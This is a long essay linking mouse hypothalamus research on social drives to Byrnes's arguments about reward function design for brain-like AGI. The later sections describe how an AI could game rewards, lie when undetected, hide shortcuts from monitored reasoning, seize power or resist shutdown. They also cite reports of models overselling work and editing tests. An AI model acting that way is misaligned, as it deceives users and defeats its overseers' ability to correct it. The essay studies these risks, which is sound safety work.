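One signal in the neural activity had a time constant of more than 50 seconds, far longer than the others, and about 20% of the neurons contributed to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the signal averaged 0.30 while a mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 during the mounting that males use to assert dominance, and 0.82 during attacks. Attacks lasted about 5 seconds on average, but the neural activity pattern associated with attacking lasted about 80 seconds. The signal therefore seems to represent how aggressive the mouse is rather than what it is doing at that moment. Mice in which the signal faded more slowly were also more aggressive.

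This fits an earlier result from the same laboratory. Caltech reported that researchers could switch a male from mounting to attacking by gradually increasing the stimulation.

The long-lasting signal might have come from another part of the brain. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this in mice by aiming a laser at single neurons, which required holding the mice's heads still. These mice couldn't fight, but watching other mice fight produced a similar signal. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the signal while a mouse fought also did so while it watched.

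After removing the fighting mice, Vinograd and colleagues used a laser to activate five of the contributing neurons in two-second pulses, with 20 seconds between pulses. The signal climbed with each pulse, stayed above its starting level between pulses, and levelled off after the third. Pulses to five neurons from a faster group produced only brief responses. This is good evidence that the hypothalamus can itself hold the state, although the laser had no obvious effect on what the restrained mice did. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) found a slowly rising signal of the same kind in females during mating.

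A lasting aggressive state in rodents resembles the "enemy" end of Byrnes's setting, but it carries over from one individual to the next. If a second intruder arrives shortly after the first has gone, a male attacks it sooner and is more likely to attack at all. A person can resent one colleague for years and still be friendly to the next one they meet, so human resentment must also depend on learned knowledge of who is who.

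Twelve years passed between the discovery that this patch can trigger attacks and the discovery of the lasting state, which gives some idea of how long such research takes. Better tools have since made it faster, but the hypothalamus has many other patches to study.

### Neurons for parenting

Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups, but the same males care for pups once they become fathers. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) tested males at different times after mating. At 10 to 12 days, the males still attacked pups. By days 17 to 20, just before their own young were due, they had stopped attacking and half were caring for pups. By days 25 to 27, all were caring for pups.

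In the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, neurons that make the signalling molecule galanin became active when mothers, fathers and virgin females looked after pups. Wu and colleagues killed many of these neurons with diphtheria toxin. Among males that lost more than half, only 2 of 14 behaved like fathers three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 littermates that got the same injection but lacked the enzyme needed to activate the toxin gene. Virgin females that lost more than half stopped caring for pups, and many attacked them. Killing a different type of neuron in the same area had no such effect.

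Switching the galanin neurons on with light had the opposite effect. Virgin males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without light, but light stopped the attack in 16 of 18 trials, and the males groomed the pups instead. They did not build nests or carry pups home, so these neurons alone don't produce the full set of parental behaviors. In fathers, the light increased grooming but reduced time spent crouching over the young. *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl, Babayan and colleagues, 2018) found that the galanin neurons receive signals from many brain areas and coordinate movement, motivation, hormones and social behavior during parenting.

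Parenting is the closest of these behaviors to kindness, but in mice it depends on a cue that people probably can't use. Mice detect pheromones with the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose. Wu and colleagues found that virgin males with a genetic defect in this organ attacked pups much less, and many cared for them. The hostility depended on smell, and the males already had a circuit for care. Adult humans have no working vomeronasal organ, so a person's hostility or tenderness toward a baby must start from other senses.

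### Loneliness and company

A lonely animal might seek company because company is pleasant or because being alone is unpleasant. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* (Matthews, Nieh and colleagues, 2016) describes neurons in the mouse brainstem whose connections changed after a short time alone, and which became more active when the mouse met another mouse again. Stimulating these neurons made mice prefer company, but also made them avoid the place where they were stimulated. The combination resembles loneliness, which is unpleasant and makes people want to see others.

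The two effects may have separate pathways. According to the review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, neurons that connect to one part of the amygdala promote sociability, while those that connect to another regulate the unpleasant feeling. A builder could therefore try to copy the wish for company without the distress.

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found two groups of neurons in the preoptic area that control the need for company, much as other pairs of neuron groups control hunger. They separated adult sister mice for up to five days, then reunited them for ten minutes. The mice spent more time interacting after longer separations. After five days apart, an hour together was enough to satisfy their need for company.

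One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when her sister returned. When the researchers switched on these "isolation" neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact and avoided the place where the neurons were stimulated. Switching the neurons off in isolated mice reduced their interest in company. The other group, the "reunion" neurons, became active when the sisters met again. Stimulating them reduced social contact in isolated mice, and mice preferred the place where they were stimulated. The reunion neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons and probably inhibit them.

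The evidence for the second group, the reunion neurons, is less complete because switching them off did not make mice seek more company. The method may have missed some of these neurons, or mice may have another way to tell when they have had enough company.

Mice apparently judge whether they are alone largely by touch. When Liu and colleagues put a perforated divider between sisters for three days, the mice could hear and smell each other but were as eager for contact afterwards as mice kept completely alone. Blind mice responded like sighted ones. Reunited mice given a drug that dulls touch took longer to satisfy their need for company.

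The researchers then let isolated mice run through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. After 30 trips, the mice were less eager for company, while trips through a bare tunnel made no difference. In small samples, the cloth quieted more than 90% of 15 isolation neurons and activated about 35% of 27 reunion neurons. A second strain of mice showed no preference for the cloth, so touch may matter less to some mice than to others.

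This is close to a complete functional specification of a social drive. We know one of its main triggers, and we know that it is unpleasant and makes a mouse seek company. Stimulating one branch of the pathway also reduces appetite. The mouse has no symbol grounding problem here, because a simple signal from the skin stands in for the idea of a companion. But a machine with the same drive could satisfy part of it with a piece of cloth, and nothing in the circuit would make it care whether its companions were well.

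The reunion neurons are in the region where Byrnes would first look for a signal that means "thinking of another person". They don't seem to carry that signal, because they responded much more to a returning sister than to a strange female, a pup or a castrated male. But the arrangement resembles the one he expects for friend and enemy.

### Helping an unconscious companion

Experiments on helping come closer to compassion. In 2025, Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported in *Science* that mice groom an unconscious cagemate, bite at its mouth and pull its tongue. This helps open the airway, and the cagemate recovers sooner. This behavior depends on oxytocin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain, and on neurons in the hypothalamus that make it.

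We can't tell from this whether the helper cares how its companion feels. An unconscious mouse shows neither pleasure nor distress, so the trigger may be the companion's failure to respond. Byrnes's proposed circuit instead reacts to what another person seems to feel. To test his idea in mice, researchers would have to vary the companion's distress while keeping its movements, smells and sounds as similar as possible. This would be hard because a mouse could detect the distress through those same cues.

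### A warning from prairie voles

A well-supported account of a social drive can turn out to be incomplete, as happened with oxytocin. Prairie voles form pair bonds, lasting attachments in which the partners prefer each other's company, attack strangers and become distressed when separated. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* explains that laboratories detect the bond with a partner preference test, in which a vole can spend time with its partner or a stranger.

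Berendzen and colleagues (2023) found that both male and female voles without working oxytocin receptors still formed pair bonds, as *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* recounts. For decades, the evidence had suggested that voles need oxytocin to bond. Giving it to females made them prefer a particular male, and a drug that blocks its receptor prevented this.

Both sets of results could be correct. The drugs block the receptor in adults whose brains developed with it, whereas the altered voles never had it and their brains may have developed another way to bond. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* notes that oxytocin may help to organise social circuits early in life, so its absence from the start would be quite different from its sudden loss. The drugs may also have affected other receptors.

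The receptor still has some role. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* reports that females without the receptor were less friendly when they first met a male, while males without it investigated new females more. The females still developed affection toward their partners.

A builder who had read only the older studies might have made attachment depend on a single signal. Liu and colleagues found that blocking oxytocin receptors during isolation made mice less eager for company afterwards, so the signal matters in a normal adult mouse. But given the vole result, a mouse that grew up without the receptor might still get lonely.

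### What people share with mice

Some social behaviors survive in mice without a cortex. In *Ann Kennedy explains the theoretical neuroscience of survival behaviors* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the neuroscientist describes mice whose cortex and hippocampus never developed because researchers had killed the cells that would have formed them. The mice learned poorly and were unusually anxious and aggressive, but they could still groom, mate, fight and escape from threats. If these behaviors depend mainly on evolutionarily old brain structures, people may have inherited some version of them.

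The human hypothalamus contains many of the same kinds of cell as the mouse hypothalamus. In *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025) measured gene activity in 433,369 cells from 11 donors and sorted them into 452 groups. They compared neurons from three parts of the hypothalamus with those of mice and found mouse counterparts for about two-thirds of the groups. Members of the team describe this atlas of cells further in the review *From identity to function*.

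One of the three parts was the ventromedial hypothalamus, where the mouse's attack neurons are. The comparison did not include the preoptic area, so we can't tell from it whether people have the neurons for parenting or loneliness. Two cells can also use similar genes but connect to different places. The atlas makes it more likely that mouse circuits have human versions, but it can't show what those versions do.

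Patients provide more direct evidence. Chen and Macosko cite reports of people who felt despair, shame or déjà vu when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus with electrodes. In the despair case, published in 1999, a woman with Parkinson's disease became profoundly sad within seconds and recovered soon after the doctors turned off the current. In 2022, Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported that stimulation near the ventromedial hypothalamus made a patient feel shame, sadness and fear, but not anger.

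The second case involves roughly the region that makes mice attack. The human region may do something different, or the electrode may have reached different neurons. In mice, stimulation just outside the attack area caused freezing and flight, so a small difference in position could explain the fear, though the shame is harder to explain from the mouse results.

Chen and Macosko also mention extreme generosity, but the work they cite is titled *Reckless generosity, Parkinson's disease and dopamine*. Many people with Parkinson's take drugs that imitate or replace dopamine, and these drugs can cause impulsive behavior, so the citation is weak evidence that stimulation makes people generous.

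These cases suggest that activity deep in the brain can produce complicated social feelings in people, but they don't show that the hypothalamus recognizes the situations that normally cause them. A patient's cortex might receive a signal for something simpler, such as a sense of threat from other people, and interpret it as shame. The current also excites passing fibres, as it does in animals.

### What may not carry over

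The important cues in the mouse circuits are mostly smells and touches. Human social life depends far more on faces, speech and thoughts about absent people. A person can feel lonely on a crowded train or feel better after a phone call, whereas the separated mouse sisters got no relief from hearing each other through a divider.

If Byrnes's theory is right, this difference may matter less than it seems. On his account, crude innate detectors train predictors that later respond to thoughts, so evolution could have replaced a smell detector with a face detector and kept much of the rest. Mouse experiments would then be a good guide to what happens after a human drive is triggered, though a poor one to what triggers it. Researchers could test this by checking whether signals from the human face detector reach the same kinds of hypothalamic cell as signals from the mouse's nose.

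No rodent experiment clearly measures guilt or pride. Suppose a rat steals food from a cagemate and then grooms that cagemate. The rat may feel something like guilt, or it may be trying to avoid a fight. Researchers could test whether it still grooms a cagemate that didn't notice the theft, but a habit learned from earlier fights could produce the same behavior. Researchers can at least ask people what they were thinking, though the answers may be wrong.

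Some human drives may have no counterpart in any other animal. Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. He doesn't know that they do, but a drive could change a great deal without new cell types if existing cells made different connections or responded more strongly. If he is right, even a complete account of the mouse hypothalamus would leave out some of what a builder needs for humanlike motives.

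The mouse work seems most useful for drives that people and mice plainly share, such as wanting company and caring for young. We learn much less from it about the wish to be admired or to treat people fairly, which a builder would also need to understand.

### What researchers can measure in people

In 2020, Livia Tomova and colleagues scanned healthy people's brains and reported that after ten hours alone, the participants' midbrains responded to pictures of social activity much as they responded to pictures of food after ten hours without eating. *Oxytocin neurons mediate the effect of social isolation via the VTA circuits* cites human findings of this kind alongside the work on lonely mice. These human findings suggest that the comparison between loneliness and hunger applies to people too.

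But scans are too coarse to identify the circuit. A typical scan measures cubes about 2 millimetres on a side, which is 8 cubic millimetres. The attack area in a mouse is at most about 0.11 cubic millimetres, so more than 70 would fit in one cube. The human equivalent is presumably larger, but a scan still couldn't separate two groups of intermingled neurons with opposite effects.

Donated brain tissue gives much finer detail. Researchers could search the human preoptic area for cells with the same combination of active genes as the mouse's isolation and reunion neurons, and trace some of their connections. The planned brain maps of several species would help. Dead tissue can't reveal what makes the cells fire, though.

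Rare mutations can link a gene to a feeling. Kennedy described a woman who feels no pain and says she has never been angry or afraid. She suggested that the woman's mutation may prevent her hypothalamus from sustaining its activity the way an aggressive mouse's does. The mouse's isolation neurons use the gene *Mc4r*, and some people become obese because their copy of it is faulty. Researchers could ask these people how lonely they get, but the answers would be hard to interpret because the gene is also active in many other cells and obesity itself can affect a person's social life.

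The most informative measurements would probably come from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for epilepsy or Parkinson's disease. Researchers could record brain activity while these patients read praise or criticism, or imagine an absent friend in trouble, and ask them what they feel. This would test the link between a thought about someone and an innate reaction, which is the part of Byrnes's theory that is hardest to test in mice. Doctors place the electrodes where treatment requires them, which is seldom in the hypothalamus, so the data would come from a few patients at a time.

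## Reward functions that developers would use by default

Someone who had worked out cortical learning would probably not wait for neuroscientists to finish mapping the hypothalamus. They would put some reward function into the machine and see what it did. One invented drive on Byrnes's list is raising a company's bank balance, which a programmer could write as

r = B(now) − B(before),

where B is the balance. Over a year, these rewards add up to the final balance minus the starting one, so the formula treats all money alike. A million from sales counts as much as a million from a loan, or a million that the machine steals from customers. The developer would presumably add a penalty for theft, but the program can only penalise thefts that it or somebody else detects.

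Yann LeCun, David Silver and Richard Sutton have published more careful proposals. All three are leading AI researchers, and like Byrnes they expect future AI to plan and act in pursuit of built-in objectives, so their proposals are a fair guide to what skilled developers would try first.

### LeCun's intrinsic cost

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine that learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. Its goals come from a "cost module", which has two parts, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The intrinsic cost is a hard-wired measure of how uncomfortable the machine is right now. The critic is a trainable predictor of future intrinsic costs. If cᵢ is the discomfort from one source and uᵢ is its weight, we can write the intrinsic cost as

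c = Σ uᵢcᵢ.

The machine acts to minimize its long-run cost, so a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

LeCun suggests that damage, extreme heat and a low battery could raise the machine's intrinsic cost, while new experiences could lower it. For social behavior, he would lower it when the machine interacts with people, receives praise or perceives joy in someone nearby, and raise it when people are in pain. He doesn't let learning change the intrinsic cost, so that the machine's behavior won't drift. He compares it to the amygdala, but on Byrnes's account the amygdala learns, so the hypothalamus and brainstem would be a closer match.

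The paper names these social drives but gives no program for them. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) first objects to the selfish drives. A machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it, and a curious machine has a reason to escape people who give it dull work. Developers could leave out hunger and pain, but a learner may need curiosity. Even a machine whose only goal is to design a better solar cell will do so more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off.

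Byrnes then guesses how LeCun might intend the missing social part to work. People watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot has company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, then freeze the network.

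If the weights are equal and pain is subtracted, a cheerful dinner might score 9 + 7 + 10 + 2 − 1 = 27. If the robot instead straps the diners to beds and gives them endless heroin, and they thank it for keeping the drip running, the scene might score 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 1 = 39. Byrnes objects that nothing in the design rules this out, though he doesn't conclude that the robot would certainly do it. The robot chooses plans by the critic's predictions, and the critic may never have learned to favour such a scene.

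Freezing the network prevents drift, but the robot can then exploit a fixed target. Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own films, and finds that certain odd textures push the score far higher than any real person does. The critic can similarly overrate unfamiliar plans, and a robot that searches widely for good plans will tend to find the overrated ones.

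*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might answer these objections. LeCun has since argued that engineers make AI reliable the same way they do turbojets and cars, by continually refining it, and that nobody simply "solves" the safety of any of them.

### Silver and Sutton's adjustable rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI trained on human data cannot go far beyond what people already know. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and Sutton invented temporal-difference learning. They want future systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. If an expert judges a cake recipe before anyone bakes it, the AI can never discover a good recipe that the expert would dismiss. They prefer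 "grounded" reward signals, such as whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty. Their other examples include profit, exam results, energy consumption and "likes".

An AI that pursued one such signal would not do whatever its user asked. They therefore propose that a neural network should choose and combine signals to suit the request. For "improve my fitness", the reward might be

r = w₁ × (heart-rate score) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) + w₃ × (steps taken).

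When a user is learning Spanish, the reward r might be their exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and a network adjusts r accordingly. The AI learns to raise r, while the network learns which r satisfies the user.

Silver and Sutton think that changing an AI's reward function in response to human feedback would often let people correct a bad one gradually. In their example, if an AI made too many paperclips, its reward function would be changed in response to signs of human concern before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when an AI acts alone for long periods.

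Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton about how future AI will learn, but thinks their plan would produce an AI that doesn't care whether its users live or die. An AI rewarded for a user's recorded steps and sleep could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to sleep, or force the user to exercise and stop anyone from turning the AI off. An AI Spanish tutor with a five-year goal could copy itself, gather money around the world and bribe the examiner.

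Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every setting leads to dangerous behavior, and Byrnes calls the range of settings a "100-dimensional snake pit". The user's satisfaction is just another measurement, and a powerful AI could raise it by threatening the user. All of these plans require an AI powerful enough to carry them out without being stopped. A fitness app on a phone doesn't have that power, so the method could work well for years, and Byrnes expects this kind of research to produce impressive demonstrations and large profits.

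The machine might also pursue something other than its reward. It chooses plans by a learned estimate of their value, which can differ from the reward function in new situations. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug, as many do, although their innate drives would score it highly. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. We approve of this, but whoever wrote the reward function would see the learner as tampering with it.

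Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which has reportedly raised about a billion dollars (*Era of Experience*, 2026). On a DeepMind podcast, he suggested that an AI could learn from people's signs of distress and happiness, but said the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Sutton asked in a talk whether people are projecting a threat onto machines that do not exist yet. Byrnes replies that Sutton readily reasons about such machines' algorithms to predict their capabilities, and could predict their motives in the same way.

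### Punishing lies

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes uses lying to illustrate a weakness of any reward that depends on evidence of good conduct. A developer may mean to punish lying, but the program can only punish the lies that someone or something detects, so in practice it punishes getting caught lying.

Suppose a successful lie gains the machine 1, the penalty for a detected lie is P, and the chance of detection is q. If the machine keeps the gain either way, the expected reward for lying is

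1 − qP.

With P = 10, lying increases the expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. Each detected lie makes the machine less likely to lie in similar situations, and each undetected one makes it more likely, so it can learn which lies go undetected. Raising P to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.1%, but it also increases the penalty when the judge mistakes a truth for a lie. If the judge mistakes 1% of surprising truths for lies, telling a surprising truth incurs an average penalty of 10, and the machine learns to say what the judge already believes.

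The machine might still learn to be honest. If lies seldom work during training, honesty may be the easiest habit to learn, and it may persist even when a lie would succeed. A commenter on one of Byrnes's posts argued that pretending to care about his friends would fail in the long run, because people are good at reading each other and it is hard to keep two stories straight. Byrnes replied that keeping them straight is easy, just as people can easily switch between discussing a television show's plot and its actors. He thinks most people find deceit tiring because of the emotions involved, which a machine without social drives would lack. Neither cited an experiment, but developers could measure how often their training rewards a lie.

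Many people feel bad about a lie that nobody will ever discover. Byrnes thinks this happens because the brain's reward function is "non-behaviorist", meaning that it depends on what the person is thinking as well as on what they do and what happens as a result. A "behaviorist" reward depends only on actions and their results. In his proposed circuit for social instincts, for example, imagining a friend's disappointment can be unpleasant even if the friend never finds out about the lie.

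A non-behaviorist reward could in principle punish the intention to deceive, but developers would have to find that intention among millions of unlabelled patterns in the machine. Training the machine against a detector of that intention might also teach it to plan its deceptions in a form that the detector misses.

### The argument for ruthlessness by default

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, turns these examples into a general argument about artificial superintelligence, or ASI. By "ruthless sociopath" he means a system that is indifferent to other people's welfare except where it affects the system's own goals. His reasoning runs as follows:

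1. Random actions would almost never build an innovative company or found a new science. If an AI does these things, something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate people, or it may search for actions that bring about the outcomes it favours, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.
3. Imitation brings human decency along with human skill, but it cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know.
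4. A superintelligence will therefore have to rely on consequentialism.
5. A search for the most effective action will not avoid lies or harm unless they make the outcome score worse. "It's good if the user is happy" becomes "maximise the probability that the user is happy", if necessary by drugging the user.
6. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that reliably prevents this, so a superintelligence will be ruthless unless somebody invents one.

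Experience with reinforcement learning supports the fifth step. In the racing game *CoastRunners*, a program learned to drive its boat in circles instead of finishing the race, because repeatedly hitting the same targets earned more points.

The second step has much less support. When a commenter asked why there should be only two explanations, Byrnes answered that if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. The commenter suggested that an AI could think at length, write good-natured and intelligent answers, and train on them. Byrnes expects mistakes to build up with each round, but he concedes that it might be good news if the method worked. The third step repeats his claim about the limits of language models, and their progress in 2026 has made that claim less certain.

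Another commenter questioned the fifth step. A planner judges its plans by concepts it has learned, which could include promise-keeping or prudence as well as money. A planner that exploits errors in its own predictions will also fail at ordinary work, so developers will have to make it cautious for commercial reasons. The same methods might make its social goals more reliable, which could reduce absurd failures such as the film with odd textures, but a planner that cares only about a bank balance would still be cautious only about losing money.

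People also show that consequentialism doesn't always lead to ruthlessness, since they plan well enough to build a civilisation and most of them care about somebody else. Byrnes attributes this concern for others to the social instincts and takes it as a sign that a suitable reward function probably exists. His conclusion is therefore about what happens if developers don't find one.

### Would ordinary engineering fix it?

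Silver, Sutton and LeCun all expect developers to correct failures as they appear. A commenter on the 2026 post added that customers won't buy unsafe AI. Byrnes expects correction to fail with capable systems because a good enough planner will prepare for it like any other obstacle, just as someone packs a lunch if they expect the cafeteria to be closed. Such a system would behave well while people were watching, so customers wouldn't know to reject it.

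One objection is that if AI improves gradually, clumsy attempts at deception should come before skilful ones and give developers a warning. Byrnes fears that developers would train away the visible signs, believe they had solved the problem and carry on. The objection succeeds only if developers can tell whether they have changed the AI's motive or just its behavior under observation.

A developer could also use many rewards instead of one, but Byrnes replies that a machine with several goals may still have none that concern people. A machine that wanted both staples and paperclips, with each extra one worth less than the last, would divide its time between them forever. Limiting the reward to the next hour would give an AI fitness coach less reason to seize power, and DeepMind researchers have studied a related method called MONA. Byrnes thinks limiting rewards this way gives up too much,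 because developers want AI that can make long-term plans.

Equally capable AIs could act as judges, as people judged one another during human evolution. Byrnes argues that a ruthless machine could copy whatever an honest one would do in front of the judges, so training would at best favor neither. Evolution also selected among reward functions, whereas developers usually write one and train only the learner. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the reward function as well. Their method might find something like a social drive if its options included one, but it would select for satisfied users rather than for a machine that cared about them.

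Written principles are a bigger problem for the bank-balance picture. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that companies already have one language model interpret a written specification or constitution and use its judgements to train another. Anyone who builds a brain-like learner will have language models available and could do the same, because the code for a reward function can call a language model. This counts against Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 2*, where he expects failures to return in the next kind of AI because programmers write reward functions in code and not in natural language.

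His better reply is that a trained judge changes how a learner games its reward but doesn't stop it. If the judge stays fixed while the learner improves, the learner may eventually find arguments or appearances that fool it. Developers could keep improving the judge too, but it would still have to rely on what it could observe, so lies could still go undetected unless it could also read the learner's thoughts.

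### What current training shows

Language models already respond to flawed rewards. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, reports that models often oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. We would expect this if training rewards models for work that looks good to an evaluator. However, a commenter who works with coding agents said that they occasionally change a test instead of fixing the program, but usually do what he intended.

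When users complained in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was dishonest, Byrnes called it a minor problem that companies would correct very soon, since they can penalise flagrant lies as easily as wrong answers. The Redwood Research report suggests that about a year later companies had not fully corrected it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a closer parallel to the lying example. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare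 cases it tried to game its grading during training.

The accident is also a warning about non-behaviorist rewards. Written reasoning is the nearest thing a language model has to thoughts that people can read, and penalising its content made it a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. A developer who rewarded a brain-like machine for having honest thoughts would have to keep that reward from making the machine's thoughts a less reliable guide too.

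Evidence from language models applies only partly to brain-like learners, because language models start by imitating human writing and brain-like learners would not. That start may explain the models' good conduct, and it may also explain some of their bad conduct, since people oversell their work too. But in any learning system, a penalty acts only on what the evaluator detects, and Google's accident shows that this can make a large difference in practice. It doesn't show how far a brain-like machine would go to avoid detection.

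Byrnes has named some results that would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning from random settings, and got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's reasoning became unrecognisable in any language and it still wasn't ruthless. The experiment without pretraining would be closest to brain-like AGI, but it would be informative only if it produced a capable system, because a weak one might be harmless only because it lacked ability.

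### A field that barely exists

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Elsewhere he guesses that making such systems more powerful gets perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort as making them safe. He wants researchers in neuroscience, AI and AI safety to work together to find reward functions that would make an AGI care about people, or to find out that none would. The commenter who raised written principles sees the same gap in work on language models, where most researchers study the effects of existing training and few try different rewards.

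Byrnes has asked Silver and Sutton to publish their reward function as pseudocode, and has offered to explain how a capable AI could game whatever they write. Researchers can check reward functions this way before anyone builds an AGI, but they will only find the flaws they can think of.

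## Whether copied social drives would make AGI safe

Understanding the social instincts before understanding the cortex would do little for safety if an AGI with those instincts were as dangerous as one without them. Byrnes hopes developers could use the drives, probably in edited form, to build an AGI that cares about people, but he doesn't claim to know that this would work. In *My AGI safety research*, he asked what would happen if somebody built such a machine and answered that he didn't know yet.

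### The argument from human kindness

*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (Byrnes, 2022, revised 2026) describes two ways to give an AGI good motives. The builder of a "controlled AGI" decides what the machine should want, such as to design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and tries to make it want that. The builder of a "social-instinct AGI" copies the innate drives that sometimes lead people to behave altruistically, and lets the machine's goals develop from those drives and its experience. This builder would know something about how the machine's goals formed, but not exactly what they were.

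Byrnes is more hopeful about the second approach because some people turn out wise and kind, which shows that a reward function can produce kindness, whereas nature contains no example of a controlled AGI. He adds that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AGIs presumably can too, and if people can't, he thinks we are in trouble whatever anyone builds.

However, the kind people in this argument all have human limits. In a discussion with a reader of his post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes agreed that the argument needs many caveats, since people are currently working toward dangerous AGI. But he maintained that some people are making the situation better and that AGIs don't have to resemble the average person. The reader answered that those people may do good partly because their intelligence is limited. If a builder limited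 an AGI's intelligence to keep it safe, somebody else could copy the design and remove the limit. Byrnes replied that he studies human motives much as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds, to learn principles that might apply to a quite different machine.

Nobody knows whether greater intelligence would change a machine's motives. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley were both brilliant, for example, but he admires Noether and despises Shockley. Even if there were a link, he would hesitate to extend it to a machine with ten times as many neurons as a person.

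He has another reason to prefer social instincts. He expects brain-like AGI to be conscious however people build it, so its welfare may matter for its own sake. If AGI ever replaced humanity, he might prefer successors with something like human social instincts, because they would be more likely to carry on human values. He says he hasn't thought about this much. It is a reason to prefer one kind of failure to another, and doesn't show that social instincts make failure less likely.

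### Why sympathy needs restraint

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines that someone has already worked out cortical learning and built a powerful machine. The machine is indifferent to people, which he argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is the default for such machines. Other groups are at most a year or two behind. The programmers ask him what reward function to use instead.

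An AGI given only sympathy reward would want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, whether or not they agreed to its methods. A person with that wish might cook dinner for a friend, but a superintelligence could strap everyone to a table and drug them. It might also kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Byrnes says there are worse futures, but he wants people to be able to live a normal life if they choose.

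He thinks approval reward, the pleasure of having others think well of us, restrains people from acting this way. Most people would hate to be drugged against their will, so someone who cares what they think has a reason not to do it. But a machine that only wanted approval could drug people into approving. The restraint has to come from pride, which depends on what someone we admire would think of the plan now.

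Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who greatly admires Hugh, a man who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest. There are two ways to score this plan:

- **By its result:** how much Hugh will approve of Alex once the trick has worked.
- **By the plan itself:** how much Hugh would approve now if he knew everything Alex intended.

The trick scores well if it is judged by its result, but badly if it is judged as a plan. Byrnes thinks people who take pride in honesty use something like the score for the plan, because they would imagine Hugh's reaction while still deciding what to do. Alex may still deceive Hugh if other motives are stronger. The example shows that a brain can care a lot about someone's approval and still have a motive not to get it by fraud.

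### Which drives to leave out

Byrnes would leave out of an AGI the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and in picking fights. In his proposed circuit, a builder could do this by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting on the friendly side. He thinks sympathy for victims and ordinary planning would be enough for such a machine to stand up to bullies. He also sees basically no use for the drives behind play, loneliness, love, lust or the wish to be feared. He would keep some reward for paying attention to people, since the machine can't sympathise with someone it ignores.

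Removing spite might make the machine misread spiteful people, because it would use the circuit to interpret other people's feelings based on what it has learned about its own. Byrnes suggests that the machine may need a little spite, perhaps only during training, or some other way to recognize it. He also warns that some of the other social instincts may have good and bad effects that are impossible to separate.

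### Whom the machine would care about

A machine could have the right social drives but apply them to the wrong things. If those drives didn't extend to people, it could be as indifferent to us as most people are to bacteria. It might also care about teddy bears and spend resources on them that could have helped people.

Byrnes thinks our crude innate detectors for other people reliably lead us to care about our families and not about bacteria, but whether we care about anything in between depends on the person and the culture. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or because their friends do. A machine that found sympathy unpleasant could also escape it, as people do, by deciding that whoever was suffering didn't matter.

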